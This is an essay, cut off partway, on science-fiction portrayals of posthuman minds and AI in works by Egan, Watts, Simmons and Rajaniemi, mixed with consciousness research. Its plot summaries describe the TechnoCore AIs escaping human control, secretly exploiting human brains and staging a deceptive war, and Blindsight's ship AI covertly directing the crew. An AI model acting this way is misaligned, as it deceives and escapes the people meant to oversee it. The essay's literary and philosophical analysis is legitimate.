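The citizens of *Diaspora* use outlooks, programs that monitor a mind and adjust it to preserve a chosen package of values and tastes. Peer had no such safeguard in *Permutation City*. An outlook runs in the exoself, the unconscious software that surrounds a citizen's mind and that only the citizen can reprogram. It corrects small drifts before they add up, which is useful to someone who may live for thousands of years.

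*Recovered Writing* (Ellis, 2014) compares two occasions when characters use an outlook. In the first, Inoshiro persuades Yatima to run one for a while in order to appreciate a work of art. Yatima feels the balance of symbols shift and says, "I'm still myself. I think." Inoshiro replies, "Pity." Years later, after a disaster that kills most of the fleshers, Inoshiro adopts an old outlook that teaches the futility of striving. Anyone who runs it can no longer change their mind about it. Yatima thinks the result is no longer Inoshiro, but has no right to reverse the change.

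Ellis applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have free will when they can have the desires they want to have. On this view, Inoshiro makes a free choice that rules out any further free choice. But the new Inoshiro presumably wants exactly the desires the outlook supplies, and so might pass Frankfurt's test. The clearer loss is that argument and experience can no longer affect Inoshiro's beliefs on the subject.

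A temporary change can also become permanent. In Egan's story "Axiomatic", which Ellis also discusses, a widower buys a brain implant that will make him believe for three days that human life is nothing special. It lets him kill his wife's murderer. When it wears off, he remembers how peaceful he felt and decides to make the belief permanent. In *Diaspora*, some fleshers made an irreversible mistake when they engineered away their capacity for language. Their descendants, called the dream apes, can't discuss whether to bring it back.

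### The polises and the fleshers

The polises could take over the Earth but leave the fleshers to live on it as they like. The asteroid in the first chapter has a chance of hitting the planet in 300,000 years, and the gleisners use a laser to push it off course. Citizens come to watch, and Inoshiro remarks with some relish that one slip would mean a painful death for the fleshers, while Konishi has backups. More powerful beings are protecting the fleshers here, but they give up little to do so and show little feeling about it.

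Twenty-one years later, a gleisner astronomer finds that two neutron stars are about to collide, millions of years earlier than theory predicts. The burst of gamma rays will wreck the Earth's atmosphere within days. Yatima and Inoshiro take over two old gleisner bodies, walk into Atlanta and offer to upload everyone. Many fleshers suspect a trick to herd them into the polises. Ellis recounts that the offer meets derision and revulsion, and that the mission saves only a few of the dying, whom it uploads without their permission. This violates the principle of consent that citizens treat as inviolable at home. Centuries of polite distance had kept the peace but left the fleshers with little reason to believe a stranger from the polises.

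### What holds expansion back

After the burst, a polis called Carter-Zimmerman sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars to understand what happened and find somewhere safe. None of the polises turns the planets into computers, as the Vile Offspring do in *Accelerando*, though no law of nature in the novel prevents it.

One restraint is that Konishi explores new kinds of mind very slowly. At one orphan every thirty years, nine centuries would produce about thirty orphans, who would have tested thirty thousand new instructions at a thousand each. A billion fields with 64 possible instructions each give 64 billion possibilities, even ignoring how the changes interact. Nobody in Konishi can foresee what a new design will do, so every test requires another childhood, whereas Good assumed that a clever enough machine could design a better one. But the citizens chose this slow pace for the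 sake of the children, and a polis with fewer scruples could grow minds by the million and delete the failures.

The other restraints on expansion are matters of taste. Citizens can have almost any experience they like on the hardware they already own, and those who look outward want knowledge more than territory. In another 1998 interview, Egan said he had meant to show the danger that such people might lose interest in the outside world altogether. For expansion, though, the bigger danger is a single polis that values growth. It would soon outnumber the others, and an outlook could keep its citizens from ever losing interest in growth. Egan's future stays peaceful because nobody with the means to expand this way wants to, and he gives no reason why that should hold for nine hundred years.

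Egan's choice of characters may make the citizens look more moderate than they are. In *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (Burnham and Raven, 2012), the critic Russell Letson points out that Egan's posthumans can redesign themselves however they like, but readers necessarily follow the ones who remain recognisable. The others appear only in glimpses.

### The threshold of understanding

Good and Vinge expected each generation of machines to surpass the last in intelligence. Egan doubts that intelligence has that much room to increase. *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), which excerpts the philosopher Russell Blackford's interview with him for the magazine *Aurealis*, quotes him as saying that humans "have already crossed a threshold" that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning.

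He bases this on an analogy with computers. A computer needs only a few simple operations to be Turing complete, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Egan's 1988 Amiga could therefore do whatever his 2008 iMac did, as long as he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. Other beings may think faster or know more facts, but they would use the same general-purpose tools. On this view, people could eventually understand aliens with a billion years of history, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

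This is a direct answer to Vinge's goldfish analogy. Mark Twain could have understood the present day because he could reason abstractly, which a goldfish can't do. Egan thinks no similar gap separates Twain from a greater intelligence. This view also explains why Egan told another interviewer in 2009 that he hates the word "transhuman", which to him suggests beings who have become incomprehensible.

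His later novels rest on the same belief. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* describes *Incandescence* (2008) as the story of a conceptual breakthrough by creatures with medieval technology who live in a habitat near a black hole. They work out the geometry of space and time from how weights vary inside the habitat. In *Schild's Ladder* (Egan, 2002), people of the far future confront a spreading region of space with different physical laws and learn to explore it. Letson recalls a rant in that book against transcendence as a shabby substitute for really understanding the universe.

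The novels are good evidence of what Egan thinks, but they can't show that he is right, because he decides what his characters can understand. He told Blackford that the posthumans in *Incandescence* can take skills from a vast library but think from moment to moment as people do now. He added that most future minds might be hard for us to relate to at all, but that there would be little point in writing a novel about them.

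### Patience, speed and memory

The analogy with computers supports a weaker claim than Egan's. A person with a pencil can follow the instructions of any program, including one that simulates an alien mind. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does the work of about 10¹⁴ computer instructions a second. Somebody who wrote out one instruction per second would need more than three million years to reproduce one second of thought, and would not learn what the thought was about. A commenter on *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a LessWrong post that sets Egan's view against Yudkowsky's, argues that one could in principle train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain in this way. If carrying out the steps counts as understanding, chimpanzees would also pass Egan's threshold. Egan must mean something stronger, that people could grasp the alien's ideas for themselves, which Turing completeness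 doesn't guarantee.

His defenders on the same page make a better argument, that writing extends both memory and attention. Anyone who can reliably follow each step of a proof can check a proof of any length, even if they can keep only a few lines in mind at once. But as a reader of Blackford's post objected, understanding may require holding many connected parts in mind at once. Students often check every line of a proof and still don't understand why the theorem is true.

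Some humans may also fall below the threshold. Some people never manage to learn linear algebra, however long they try. One commenter attributed this to short attention spans, which would leave Egan's principle intact. Another replied that it is still a limit, whatever the cause, which seems right for practical purposes.

Other critics find it suspicious that the highest level of general intelligence should be the one humans needed to invent farming. This objection is weaker than it looks. If abstract reasoning is what makes farming, writing and science possible, then any species would begin to build a civilisation soon after crossing the threshold for such reasoning, when it was still only just above it.

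The most serious difficulty is that an opponent can win without being incomprehensible. A reader of Blackford's post noted that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. With a gap of that size, the stronger player should take ten of every eleven points, even though the loser could follow each move afterwards. Speed and numbers have the same effect. A LessWrong commenter observed that even if an AI were no cleverer than Einstein, most people could not follow thousands of Einsteins thinking a thousand times faster.

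Egan's analogy allows for this. He says that the Amiga can do everything the iMac can "apart from responding to external events in real time", and wars, markets and negotiations happen in real time. In a 2008 online discussion, he apparently answered that people could use unconscious software tools to keep up with a thinking machine. That might work if they had the tools early enough and could trust the results, but the threshold doesn't ensure either. In the *Aurealis* interview, he also granted that an AI which repeatedly rewrites itself to become cleverer doesn't obviously violate physics or logic. He objected to people who treat it as overwhelmingly likely, which is separate from the argument about comprehension.

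*Diaspora* itself contains an example of how much speed matters. The fleshers can understand colliding neutron stars, and they would probably have accepted the warning if they'd had a few years to check the measurements, but they had only days. The citizens live about a thousand times faster, so each day gives them nearly three years to think.

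## Watts's Blindsight: intelligence without consciousness

Egan thinks any two minds capable of abstract reasoning could eventually understand each other. In *Blindsight* (Watts, 2006), a crew from Earth meets aliens that out-think people but seem to experience nothing. Peter Watts, a Canadian writer with a doctorate in marine biology, uses the encounter to ask what consciousness is good for, and several of his characters come to suspect it is a handicap. A reviewer in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade* (2011) thought it the best hard science fiction novel of its decade but was unconvinced by parts of its central argument.

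### The ideas behind the plot

Consciousness here means felt experience. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) defines it by examples, such as the sting of a pinched hand or a tune hummed silently. The brain also does a lot that nobody feels, such as working out an object's shape from the light on the retina. Self-awareness is the separate ability to think about oneself, and much of the dispute over the novel comes from confusing it with consciousness.

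The title refers to a condition that can follow damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can often point to a light or tell which way a line slopes. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described this in 1974 in a patient they called D.B., who was surprised to learn how well he had done. Signals from his eyes were still reaching other parts of the brain.

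The Chinese room is a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. The replies are good enough to pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. A common objection is that the whole system understands, rulebook included. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not know what the symbols meant.

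A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no conscious experience. Watts's characters use "zombie" more loosely, for anything that behaves intelligently without being conscious.

### What the crew finds out

Late in the twenty-first century, a swarm of alien probes burns up over Earth. The crew of the ship *Theseus* goes looking for their source and finds a city-sized structure growing in orbit around a dark failed star, half a light year from Earth. The structure calls itself Rorschach and speaks fluent, idiomatic English.

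The ship's linguist, Susan James, shares her brain with three other personalities, who take turns talking to Rorschach. They become suspicious because it seems to answer questions without telling them anything. One, Sascha, sends a remark about cousins, nephews and Neandertals that contains three deliberate ambiguities. Rorschach asks a follow-up question but doesn't ask what she meant. She uses a made-up word, and Rorschach carries on. She then insults it obscenely, but it sounds as friendly as before the next time it calls. James concludes that Rorschach has worked out the rules of human conversation by observation, and that "pattern-matching doesn't equal comprehension". The ship's biologist, Isaac Szpindel, calls it a Chinese room.

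This is weak evidence, since a diplomat might also ignore an insult and not question an odd word. When the crew send a probe closer, Rorschach remarks that some high-priced consultant must have told them there is nothing to worry about. Then it threatens to kill James first. Szpindel notes that James had told it her name, so the threat may mean nothing. But the remark about the consultant is close to the truth, and whatever produced it had a working model of what the crew believed.

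Rorschach grows its own inhabitants, many-armed creatures that the crew call scramblers. Their sensory and motor nerves double as thinking tissue when idle, so a small nervous system can do a lot. One scrambler stays hidden by moving only while its observers' eyes are jumping between points, when human vision briefly shuts down. Scramblers had never met human eyes before, so Szpindel's replacement, Robert Cunningham, concludes that the scrambler invented the trick on the spot.

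The crew capture two scramblers and hurt them with microwaves until they answer questions. The captives produce proofs and theorems to make the microwaves stop. In what she calls a warm-up exercise, James asks one of them to name the objects on its screen: a pyramid, a star, a scrambler and Rorschach. It leaves out the scrambler, then answers correctly after another burst of microwaves. She suggests that scramblers have something like blindsight in all their senses, so they know the answers but don't know that they know. The narrator later decides that the creature had listed the things it was aware of, which did not include itself.

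When people ask whether a dog is conscious, they may want to know if it really understands things, if it is aware of itself, or if it has experiences. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates these questions. The conversation with Rorschach bears on understanding, and the test with the screen bears on self-awareness, though one mistake by a dying animal is weak evidence. Nothing the crew does tests for experience. The scramblers react to microwaves as an animal in pain would, and Cunningham argues that a simple feedback rule could make any creature pull away from heat. He is right, but that only means the reaction isn't evidence for or against the scramblers feeling pain.

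### The narrator, the vampire and the ship

The narrator, Siri Keeton, lost half his brain to epilepsy surgery as a child, and lost much of his sense of what other people feel. He coped by watching people and copying suitable behaviour. As an adult he is a "synthesist", who reports on experts' work that is too advanced for their employers to follow, though he doesn't understand it himself. He calls himself a Chinese room. When his girlfriend, Chelsea, objects that he doesn't really know the languages he translates, he gives the standard reply that the system does.

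Later, Chelsea is dying and calls to say goodbye. Keeton spends hours searching recorded deathbed conversations for the right thing to say, finds no rule that fits, and never answers. He badly wants to talk to her, which suggests he feels much more than he can express.

Jukka Sarasti, the commander, is a vampire. In the novel, vampires were a human subspecies that preyed on other humans and died out because the sight of right angles gave them seizures. People have since recreated them for their intelligence. Keeton comes to believe that vampires had only a dreamlike awareness and were on their way to losing it. Amanda Bates commands the robot soldiers as a safety precaution, and she admits that they react faster without her. Her judgement slows the machines down more as they improve.

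The ship's AI, which the crew call the Captain, normally speaks only to Sarasti. In the final battle a robot kills Sarasti, and the Captain uses his corpse to type messages. Keeton asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything for himself. The Captain replies that people dislike taking orders from machines and are happier this way. Keeton escapes alone. On the journey home he notices that music has almost vanished from the radio, and he suspects that vampires are replacing humanity. He thinks he may soon be the only conscious being in the universe, but concedes that a zombie would be good at faking consciousness.

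### The case against consciousness

Sarasti makes his case by attacking Keeton. First he lets oxygen, which is poisonous to scramblers, into their cells, and they go on solving problems as well as before. Then he stabs Keeton through the hand. Keeton is so fixated on the pain that he misses a robot attacking from behind. "So much more aware, so much less perceptive," Sarasti tells him. The argument runs through several scenes, roughly as follows:

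1. People do most skilled things without awareness of how they do them. Pianists play worse when they think about their fingers, and scientific insights often arrive ready-made.
2. Learning doesn't require awareness either, since software learns from experience.
3. Awareness is slow, uses energy and distracts an animal from other threats.
4. Natural selection tends to remove whatever costs more than it contributes.
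5. So intelligence without consciousness should be normal in the universe, and conscious minds should last only where they have no serious competitors.

James objects that natural selection would already have removed consciousness if it were so harmful. Sarasti replies that selection favours whatever beats the available alternatives, which may be far from the best design. He compares people to flightless birds on a remote island, which do well until predators arrive. The biology is sound, but his argument works only if a better design is possible, and the scramblers are his only example.

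Watts is more cautious than his vampire. In his notes to the novel, he writes that natural selection would probably have weeded out consciousness if it were useless, as others argue, and that he hopes they are right. He calls the book "a thought experiment, a game of Just suppose and What if".

### Human talk as an attack

If the scramblers have no inner life, much of what people say would make no sense to them. Keeton imagines how such a mind would interpret a broadcast from Earth. The signal is too structured to be an accident, but it is full of remarks about enjoyment, appreciation and hatred that contain nothing useful. Decoding it wastes effort, so it works like a virus. Relatives and allies don't send viruses, so it must be an attack. On this account, humanity attacked first, before the two sides met, and an offer of peace would only make matters worse.

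The reasoning is clever but has a large gap. Reports of feelings contain useful information because they help a listener predict what the speaker will do. Even a predator with no feelings would benefit from knowing that its prey was frightened. Rorschach has also learned to imitate human small talk, so it must have noticed that people constantly exchange such messages without harm. It could more easily have concluded that humans are noisy. The plot requires Rorschach to predict people in battle but misunderstand their everyday talk.

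### What the experiments found

Watts's notes contain 144 numbered references, and some of the research has held up better than the rest.

Unconscious perception can be impressive. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described T.N., a man whose strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He normally used a cane, but he walked down a corridor full of boxes and other obstacles without it and didn't bump into any of them.

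But blindsight patients make poor use of what they detect. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked another patient, G.Y., to bet money on his guesses. He guessed correctly in about 70 percent of 200 trials in his blind field, when chance would have given him 50 percent. He could have made the most money by betting high every time, but he bet high on only about half of the trials he got right. A scrambler with all the limits of blindsight would presumably hesitate and seldom act on what it knew, whereas Watts's scramblers improvise tactics within a fraction of a second. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that such patients may have faint conscious vision which they are reluctant to report, in which case blindsight isn't a clear example of seeing without experience.

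Sarasti's speech also relies on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. The body, Sarasti claims, begins to act half a second before the conscious self chooses, and by then the signal is already halfway down the arm. In Libet's 1983 study, volunteers flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Libet compared these reports with electrical recordings from the scalp, averaged over 40 movements:

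| Event | Average time before the muscle moved |
|---|---|
| Brain activity begins to build up | 550 milliseconds |
| Volunteer feels the urge to move | 200 milliseconds |

The build-up therefore began about a third of a second before the urge. But a signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the wrist, so the urge came well before any signal left for the arm, not after, as Sarasti claims.

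Watts's notes mention two papers that complicate Libet's finding, but a more serious challenge came after the novel. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the build-up reflects random drift in brain activity rather than a decision. When nothing forces the timing of a movement, people tend to move when the drift crosses a threshold. Recordings aligned to the moment of movement and averaged will therefore show a gradual rise, because people tend to move after activity has drifted upwards. To test this, the researchers interrupted volunteers with clicks and asked them to move at once. As the model predicted, the quickest responses tended to come when activity had already drifted towards the threshold. On this account the decision comes when the drift crosses the threshold, which is much closer to when people report the urge to move.

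Watts received what he called "very timely experimental support" as the book went through copy-editing. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had given students descriptions of four imaginary cars, one of which was clearly the best. Some students then thought about their choice for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When each car had twelve attributes, about 60 percent of the distracted students picked the best one, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about it. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 399 people and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed the earlier studies and concluded that the positive results came mainly from small samples. Even the original experiment gave Watts limited support, because the distracted students were conscious when they read the descriptions and when they chose.

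Nobody has measured the disadvantages of consciousness separately from those of other thinking. Watts cites fruit flies that learn well but lose to duller flies in competition for food, and admits that this is a disadvantage of intelligence rather than consciousness. General anaesthesia cuts the brain's energy use by roughly half, but it also shuts down much of the brain's other work.

He also notes that orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors more reliably than chimpanzees do, although chimpanzees have larger brains for their size, and he wonders whether self-awareness is something more intelligent animals outgrow. Later work makes the pattern look doubtful. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, tried to scrape off a mark they could see only in a mirror. Whether these fish are self-aware or the test measures something simpler,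 it is a poor basis for ranking apes by self-awareness.

### Could the scramblers be conscious after all?

According to global workspace theory, which Schwitzgebel calls probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including memory, planning and speech. Consciousness would then be how the brain achieves some kinds of flexible control, rather than a wasteful extra. G.Y.'s bets fit the theory well, because what he detected could guide his forced guesses but not his betting strategy. The scramblers combine their senses, invent tactics and answer questions in a new language. If they do this by sharing information widely, the theory implies that they are conscious.

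Watts could reply that evolution might have found another way to do the same things. Nobody can rule this out, but this reply would weaken his use of human evidence. Human awareness is slower than human reflexes, but we can infer little from this about an unknown design that has to plan as well as react.

The concert pianist raises a different difficulty, because she may stop thinking about her fingers, or even about herself, but she still hears the music. Many of Watts's examples similarly suggest that people perform better when they stop monitoring themselves, which they can do without losing conscious experience. A baby probably feels pain long before it has any idea of itself, while a robot can keep an accurate model of its own body and perhaps feel nothing. The scramblers must have such a model, because an animal can't hide from an observer without keeping track of its own limbs. A mind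 that can reason about everything except itself may also be harder to build than one without that restriction.

Philosophical zombies clarify the problem with the argument that evolution would remove consciousness to save energy. A zombie is a physical duplicate of a person but lacks consciousness. It uses exactly as much energy as that person, so natural selection could not favour either over the other. If evolution can save energy by removing consciousness, then consciousness must involve some physical process that an animal could do without. Watts's evidence points to self-monitoring and deliberate attention, but a creature that lost both might still feel.

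Monochrome's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2019), a short review on a personal blog, jokingly offers to accept Watts's argument if he reveals that he wrote the book unconsciously. The joke is fair, because planning a novel takes months of deliberate work that people don't do while sleepwalking.

### Echopraxia and the Atlantic essay

Watts returned to this world in *Echopraxia* (2014), set fourteen years after the alien probes arrived, according to Seliger's *My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight*. Its zombies are people who have lost their consciousness, some to a virus and some to surgery. The main character, Daniel Brüks, is a biologist with few enhancements. He falls in with an order of monks who have linked their brains into a hive mind and make discoveries that ordinary scientists can't follow. A vampire named Valerie, with a squad of zombie soldiers, outmanoeuvres nearly everybody.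 Brüks is conscious throughout but understands very little of what is happening to him. Seliger thinks the book is about whether humans are essential, and Brüks's experience suggests that they are not.

In *Conscious AI Is the Second Scariest Kind*, a 2024 article about real AI for *The Atlantic*, Watts says everyone knows AIs are dangerous, but fewer people admit they are intelligent, and fewer still that they might be conscious. The title's ranking fits the novel, where the most dangerous minds are those that may feel nothing.

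Other writers worry more about conscious AI. *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike*, an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, questions the assumption that machines will become conscious simply by getting smarter. It also warns that a conscious AI would have interests of its own, which would make it harder to control. But a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it tries to win. An AI that competes with people for resources would therefore be a threat whether or not it was conscious.

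### Language models and scramblers

Rorschach now reminds many readers of chatbots. Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026) finds the premise much easier to accept than in 2006, because billions of people now talk to intelligent programs that, the reviewer hopes, have no conscious self-awareness. Rorschach learned to talk by finding patterns in human conversation, much as a language model does from text. The crew argue about whether such a fluent speaker understands anything, as people now do about chatbots.

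The comparison fails in several places. A current language model would probably pass Sascha's test, since it could point out that her invented word doesn't exist, ask which cousins she meant and respond to the insult. Passing would be good evidence of understanding in the practical sense, but would leave open whether the model felt anything.

Language models also have no trouble with the kind of talk that supposedly baffles scramblers, because the human writing they learned from is full of selves and feelings. A model may describe a rich inner life or deny having one, depending largely on how its developers trained it, so its statements are weak evidence of whether it is conscious. Scramblers would be better test subjects in this respect, because nobody taught them what people say about consciousness.

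Some models can also monitor themselves to a limited extent. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activity pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and almost never reported one when he had added nothing. This is an unreliable kind of self-awareness, roughly what James was testing for, but it doesn't show that the models experience anything.

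### Can anyone settle the question?

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality, not for being wrong, as Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* points out.

Experts disagree widely about whether AI can be conscious and, if so, when. Schwitzgebel reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 percent. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender are among those who think it is far off, if it is possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100.

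Schwitzgebel argues that people will build thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone knows the answer. He lists ten features that might be essential to all conscious experience. For example, every experience may involve some awareness of itself, or may have to be available for planning and memory. If the first feature is essential and the scramblers really have no self-awareness, they feel nothing, but if it isn't essential, they may feel a great deal. Schwitzgebel expects the uncertainty about AI to last because, he argues, neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can identify the essential features, and science won't do so soon.

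That conclusion is slightly too strong. Someone who doesn't know which features are essential can still be more confident that a system with all ten is conscious than that a system with none is. But a system with all ten might feel nothing if consciousness also depends on living tissue, as some researchers suspect. The uncertainty will probably last long enough to matter, and people could make serious mistakes in either direction, by mistreating beings that can suffer or by sacrificing human interests for machines that have no interests of their own.

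### A future with nobody to enjoy it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how the second mistake could end. Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings.

Competition could produce such a society much as Sarasti describes, with markets taking the place of natural selection. As in the Economics 2.0 of *Accelerando*, those who replaced parts of their minds with more efficient modules would outcompete those who didn't. Eventually the modules might trade directly with one another, with no complete minds left.

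This scenario depends on the same doubtful premise as the novel, that a mind can work just as well without consciousness. If global workspace theory is right, efficient minds may need to be conscious, and there would be somebody to enjoy the results. If it is wrong, the loss of consciousness could be hard to detect, because production would keep rising and the remaining systems could still talk fluently about feelings. Unlike the scramblers' ancestors, people can regulate a market, but they would have to choose which kinds of mind to protect before they knew which ones were conscious.

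## The TechnoCore and the Sobornost: collectives of machine and copied minds

Dan Simmons and Hannu Rajaniemi imagined collectives whose members have their own goals and fight over them, unlike Watts's scramblers, which seem to want only what Rorschach wants. The TechnoCore, in Simmons's four Hyperion novels (1989–1997), is a society of AIs that supplies people with technology they can't do without. The Sobornost, in Rajaniemi's trilogy (2010–2014), consists of copied human minds, most of them slaves.

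### The TechnoCore's factions

Some eight centuries from now, the Hegemony of Man governs about two hundred worlds. It depends on farcasters, doorways that take a traveller instantly from one planet to another. People live on one planet and work on another, and a rich poet owns a house with rooms on three dozen worlds. The AIs of the Core provided the farcasters, which no human understands. The AIs broke away from human control three centuries before the story opens, without bloodshed, and have since behaved as allies. They look after the data networks, and the government relies on their forecasts.

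In *Hyperion*, the detective Brawne Lamia learns about the Core's politics from a client, Johnny. He is a cybrid, a human body with an AI for a mind, and the Core modelled his personality on the poet John Keats. Somebody has tried to kill him. He describes three factions:

- The Stables include the oldest AIs. They think the Core still needs people and want to go on living alongside them.
- The Volatiles led the break with humanity. They have concluded that people are no longer useful and have become a threat, so they want to exterminate them.
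- The Ultimates care only about building an Ultimate Intelligence, a mind so powerful that it would amount to a god. They would accept the end of humanity, or of the Core itself, in exchange.

So the Core has no single policy towards people. The Ultimates bear people no ill will, but nobody can bargain with a faction that doesn't mind dying. The other AIs have the same reason as Good's selfish machine to hesitate before building a mind that surpasses everything, since it would also surpass them.

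Simmons explained the Core's origin only in the last book, *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), where a young prophet named Aenea traces it to a real experiment. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and let it multiply, with random errors, inside a simulated computer called Tierra. A program of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying itself and used its neighbours' code instead. Later programs used these parasites' processor time to make copies of their own code. Aenea says that the Core's ancestors were programs of this kind, which became more intelligent but remained parasitic.

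Her history explains the AIs' methods better than their aims. Humans also descend from creatures without sympathy, so that ancestry alone can't explain what the AIs want. The Stables at least understand that a parasite does badly when its host dies.

### Brains in the farcasters

In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the characters learn that the Core's hardware is inside the farcaster network. Whenever someone steps through a portal, the AIs use that person's brain to work on the Ultimate Intelligence.

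This is hard to justify as engineering. If a hundred billion people each lose one second of thought a day, the Core gains the equivalent of about 1.2 million brains working full time, since a day has 86,400 seconds. AIs that can build minds far beyond the human level could presumably build 1.2 million processors as good as a brain, and would not have to hide them. The later books suggest a better reason for using people. Human minds can reach a medium called the Void Which Binds, which the AIs exploit without understanding it. This makes people hard to replace, but only because Simmons gives them an invented ability.

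The Core's main advantage is that people can't do without it. Meina Gladstone, who heads the Hegemony's government, discovers this during a war. The Core has attacked the Hegemony's worlds and blamed the Ousters, humans who live in deep space. It then offers her a weapon that would kill far more people than the Core admits. She orders her forces to destroy every farcaster at once. Worlds that imported their food starve, families with homes on several planets never meet again, and civilisation collapses in many places.

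Each traveller acted reasonably in using a farcaster, and in that respect the Hegemony's decline resembles the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Simmons adds secrecy, since the evidence that people should give up the farcasters was hidden inside the service itself, while every year of convenience made giving them up harder. A Hegemony that had kept enough slow ships and local farms could have switched off the farcasters with much less harm, but it would have had to maintain those ships and farms during centuries when they looked pointless.

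The Core survives Gladstone's order. Almost three centuries later, the Catholic Church rules most of human space because it controls the cruciform, a parasite that brings its wearer back from the dead. The Core secretly supplies the technology for these resurrections and uses the wearers' brains as it once used the travellers'. The wearers now depend on the Core for eternal life, which is harder to give up than travel.

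### The Founders and their gogols

Rajaniemi, a Finn with a doctorate in string theory, explains very little in his novels. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi* (2010) finds about four ways to read the first book, starting with "Greg Egan-style radical hard SF". SelfAwarePatterns' *A darker vision of the post singularity* (2015) notes that in the trilogy's history, people learned to upload minds before they had general AI. A few early uploads, the Founders, copied themselves on an enormous scale and now rule the inner solar system. SciFiNow's 2010 interview, *Hannu Rajaniemi*, calls the Sobornost "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective".

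A copied mind is called a gogol, after Nikolai Gogol, whose novel *Dead Souls* (1842) follows a swindler who buys dead serfs still listed on the tax rolls. Like serfs, gogols are property. They guide weapons, sift intelligence and do much of the work that ordinary software does today. In *Review of The Quantum Thief*, Hockings likens them to Hanson's ems, although Hanson's uploaded lawyer agrees to each copy and her copies earn wages.

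Most gogols descend from the Founders, but some began as other people. Pirates steal minds on Mars. One character remembers an earlier trade, in which she persuaded parents in disaster areas to give up their children. The children were trained and uploaded at a camp in the Ordos desert.

The copies of one Founder form a copyclan, and a lower-case name marks a member, so a "chen" is a copy of Matjek Chen. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy*, these copies split off at different times, and the level of a copy's task determines how many of the Founder's key memories it holds. Like a security clearance, this limits what an enemy can learn by capturing a junior copy. The most numerous copies therefore have the least of what made the Founder who he was.

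The Sobornost builds its tools from human minds partly because it fears the alternative. In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, the essayist Gwern explains that minds designed purely for power and growth, which the characters call Dragons, are possible in this world. Dragons have no human values, nobody can control them, and all sides have agreed not to build them. The Sobornost has to work to contain the ones that exist. Vinge used invented physics to keep superhuman minds away from people, whereas Rajaniemi relies on a treaty, which holds until Chen releases Dragons on the Earth.

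### Fedorov's Common Task

The official purpose of the Sobornost is the Great Common Task, which is to abolish death and reverse the deaths that have already happened. Rajaniemi took the idea from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian. Fedorov thought that progress had always let the living profit from the dead, and that sons could meet their obligation to their fathers only by resurrecting them. He wanted scientists to find the scattered matter of each body and reassemble it. Every generation would raise the one before, back to the first human beings. The surplus population would then settle in outer space, according to The Berliner's *Resurrection for everyone*.

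Fedorov's ideas became the basis of Russian cosmism, which Vidokle and Zhilyaev (2017) define in *Art without Death* by its aim of using technology to bring everyone who ever lived back to life materially. The word *sobornost* also comes from Russian religious thought, where it means a community held together by love, whose members remain free. Rajaniemi uses it with grim irony as the name of a slave empire.

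Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead physically, but the Founders want to bring them back as software. They believe a person is a pattern, so nothing is safe until someone has copied it. This explains why they hate quantum technology, since quantum states can't be copied, and why they want so much power. The Kirkus review of *The Fractal Prince* gives the collective's ultimate goal as "total control of reality itself", which is roughly what it would need to recover every detail of the past.

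Even then the Task might not bring back the people who died. Many different lives could have left the same few letters and bones, so a reconstructed ancestor may be a new person with a plausible history, like the resimulated people on Saturn in *Accelerando*. The doctrine is also dangerous if it's true, because a ruler who expects to bring everybody back can treat killing or enslaving them as minor and temporary.

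### The Dilemma Prison and the All-Defector

*The Quantum Thief* (Rajaniemi, 2010) opens in a Sobornost prison made of millions of glass cells. Jean le Flambeur, a thief, plays games against the prisoners in the four cells around his. On this particular day, both players have guns, and each decides whether to shoot. His description of the stakes matches a prisoner's dilemma, which Hofstadter (1985) illustrates with these amounts:

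| | Other holds fire | Other shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold fire** | 3 each | You get 0, other gets 5 |
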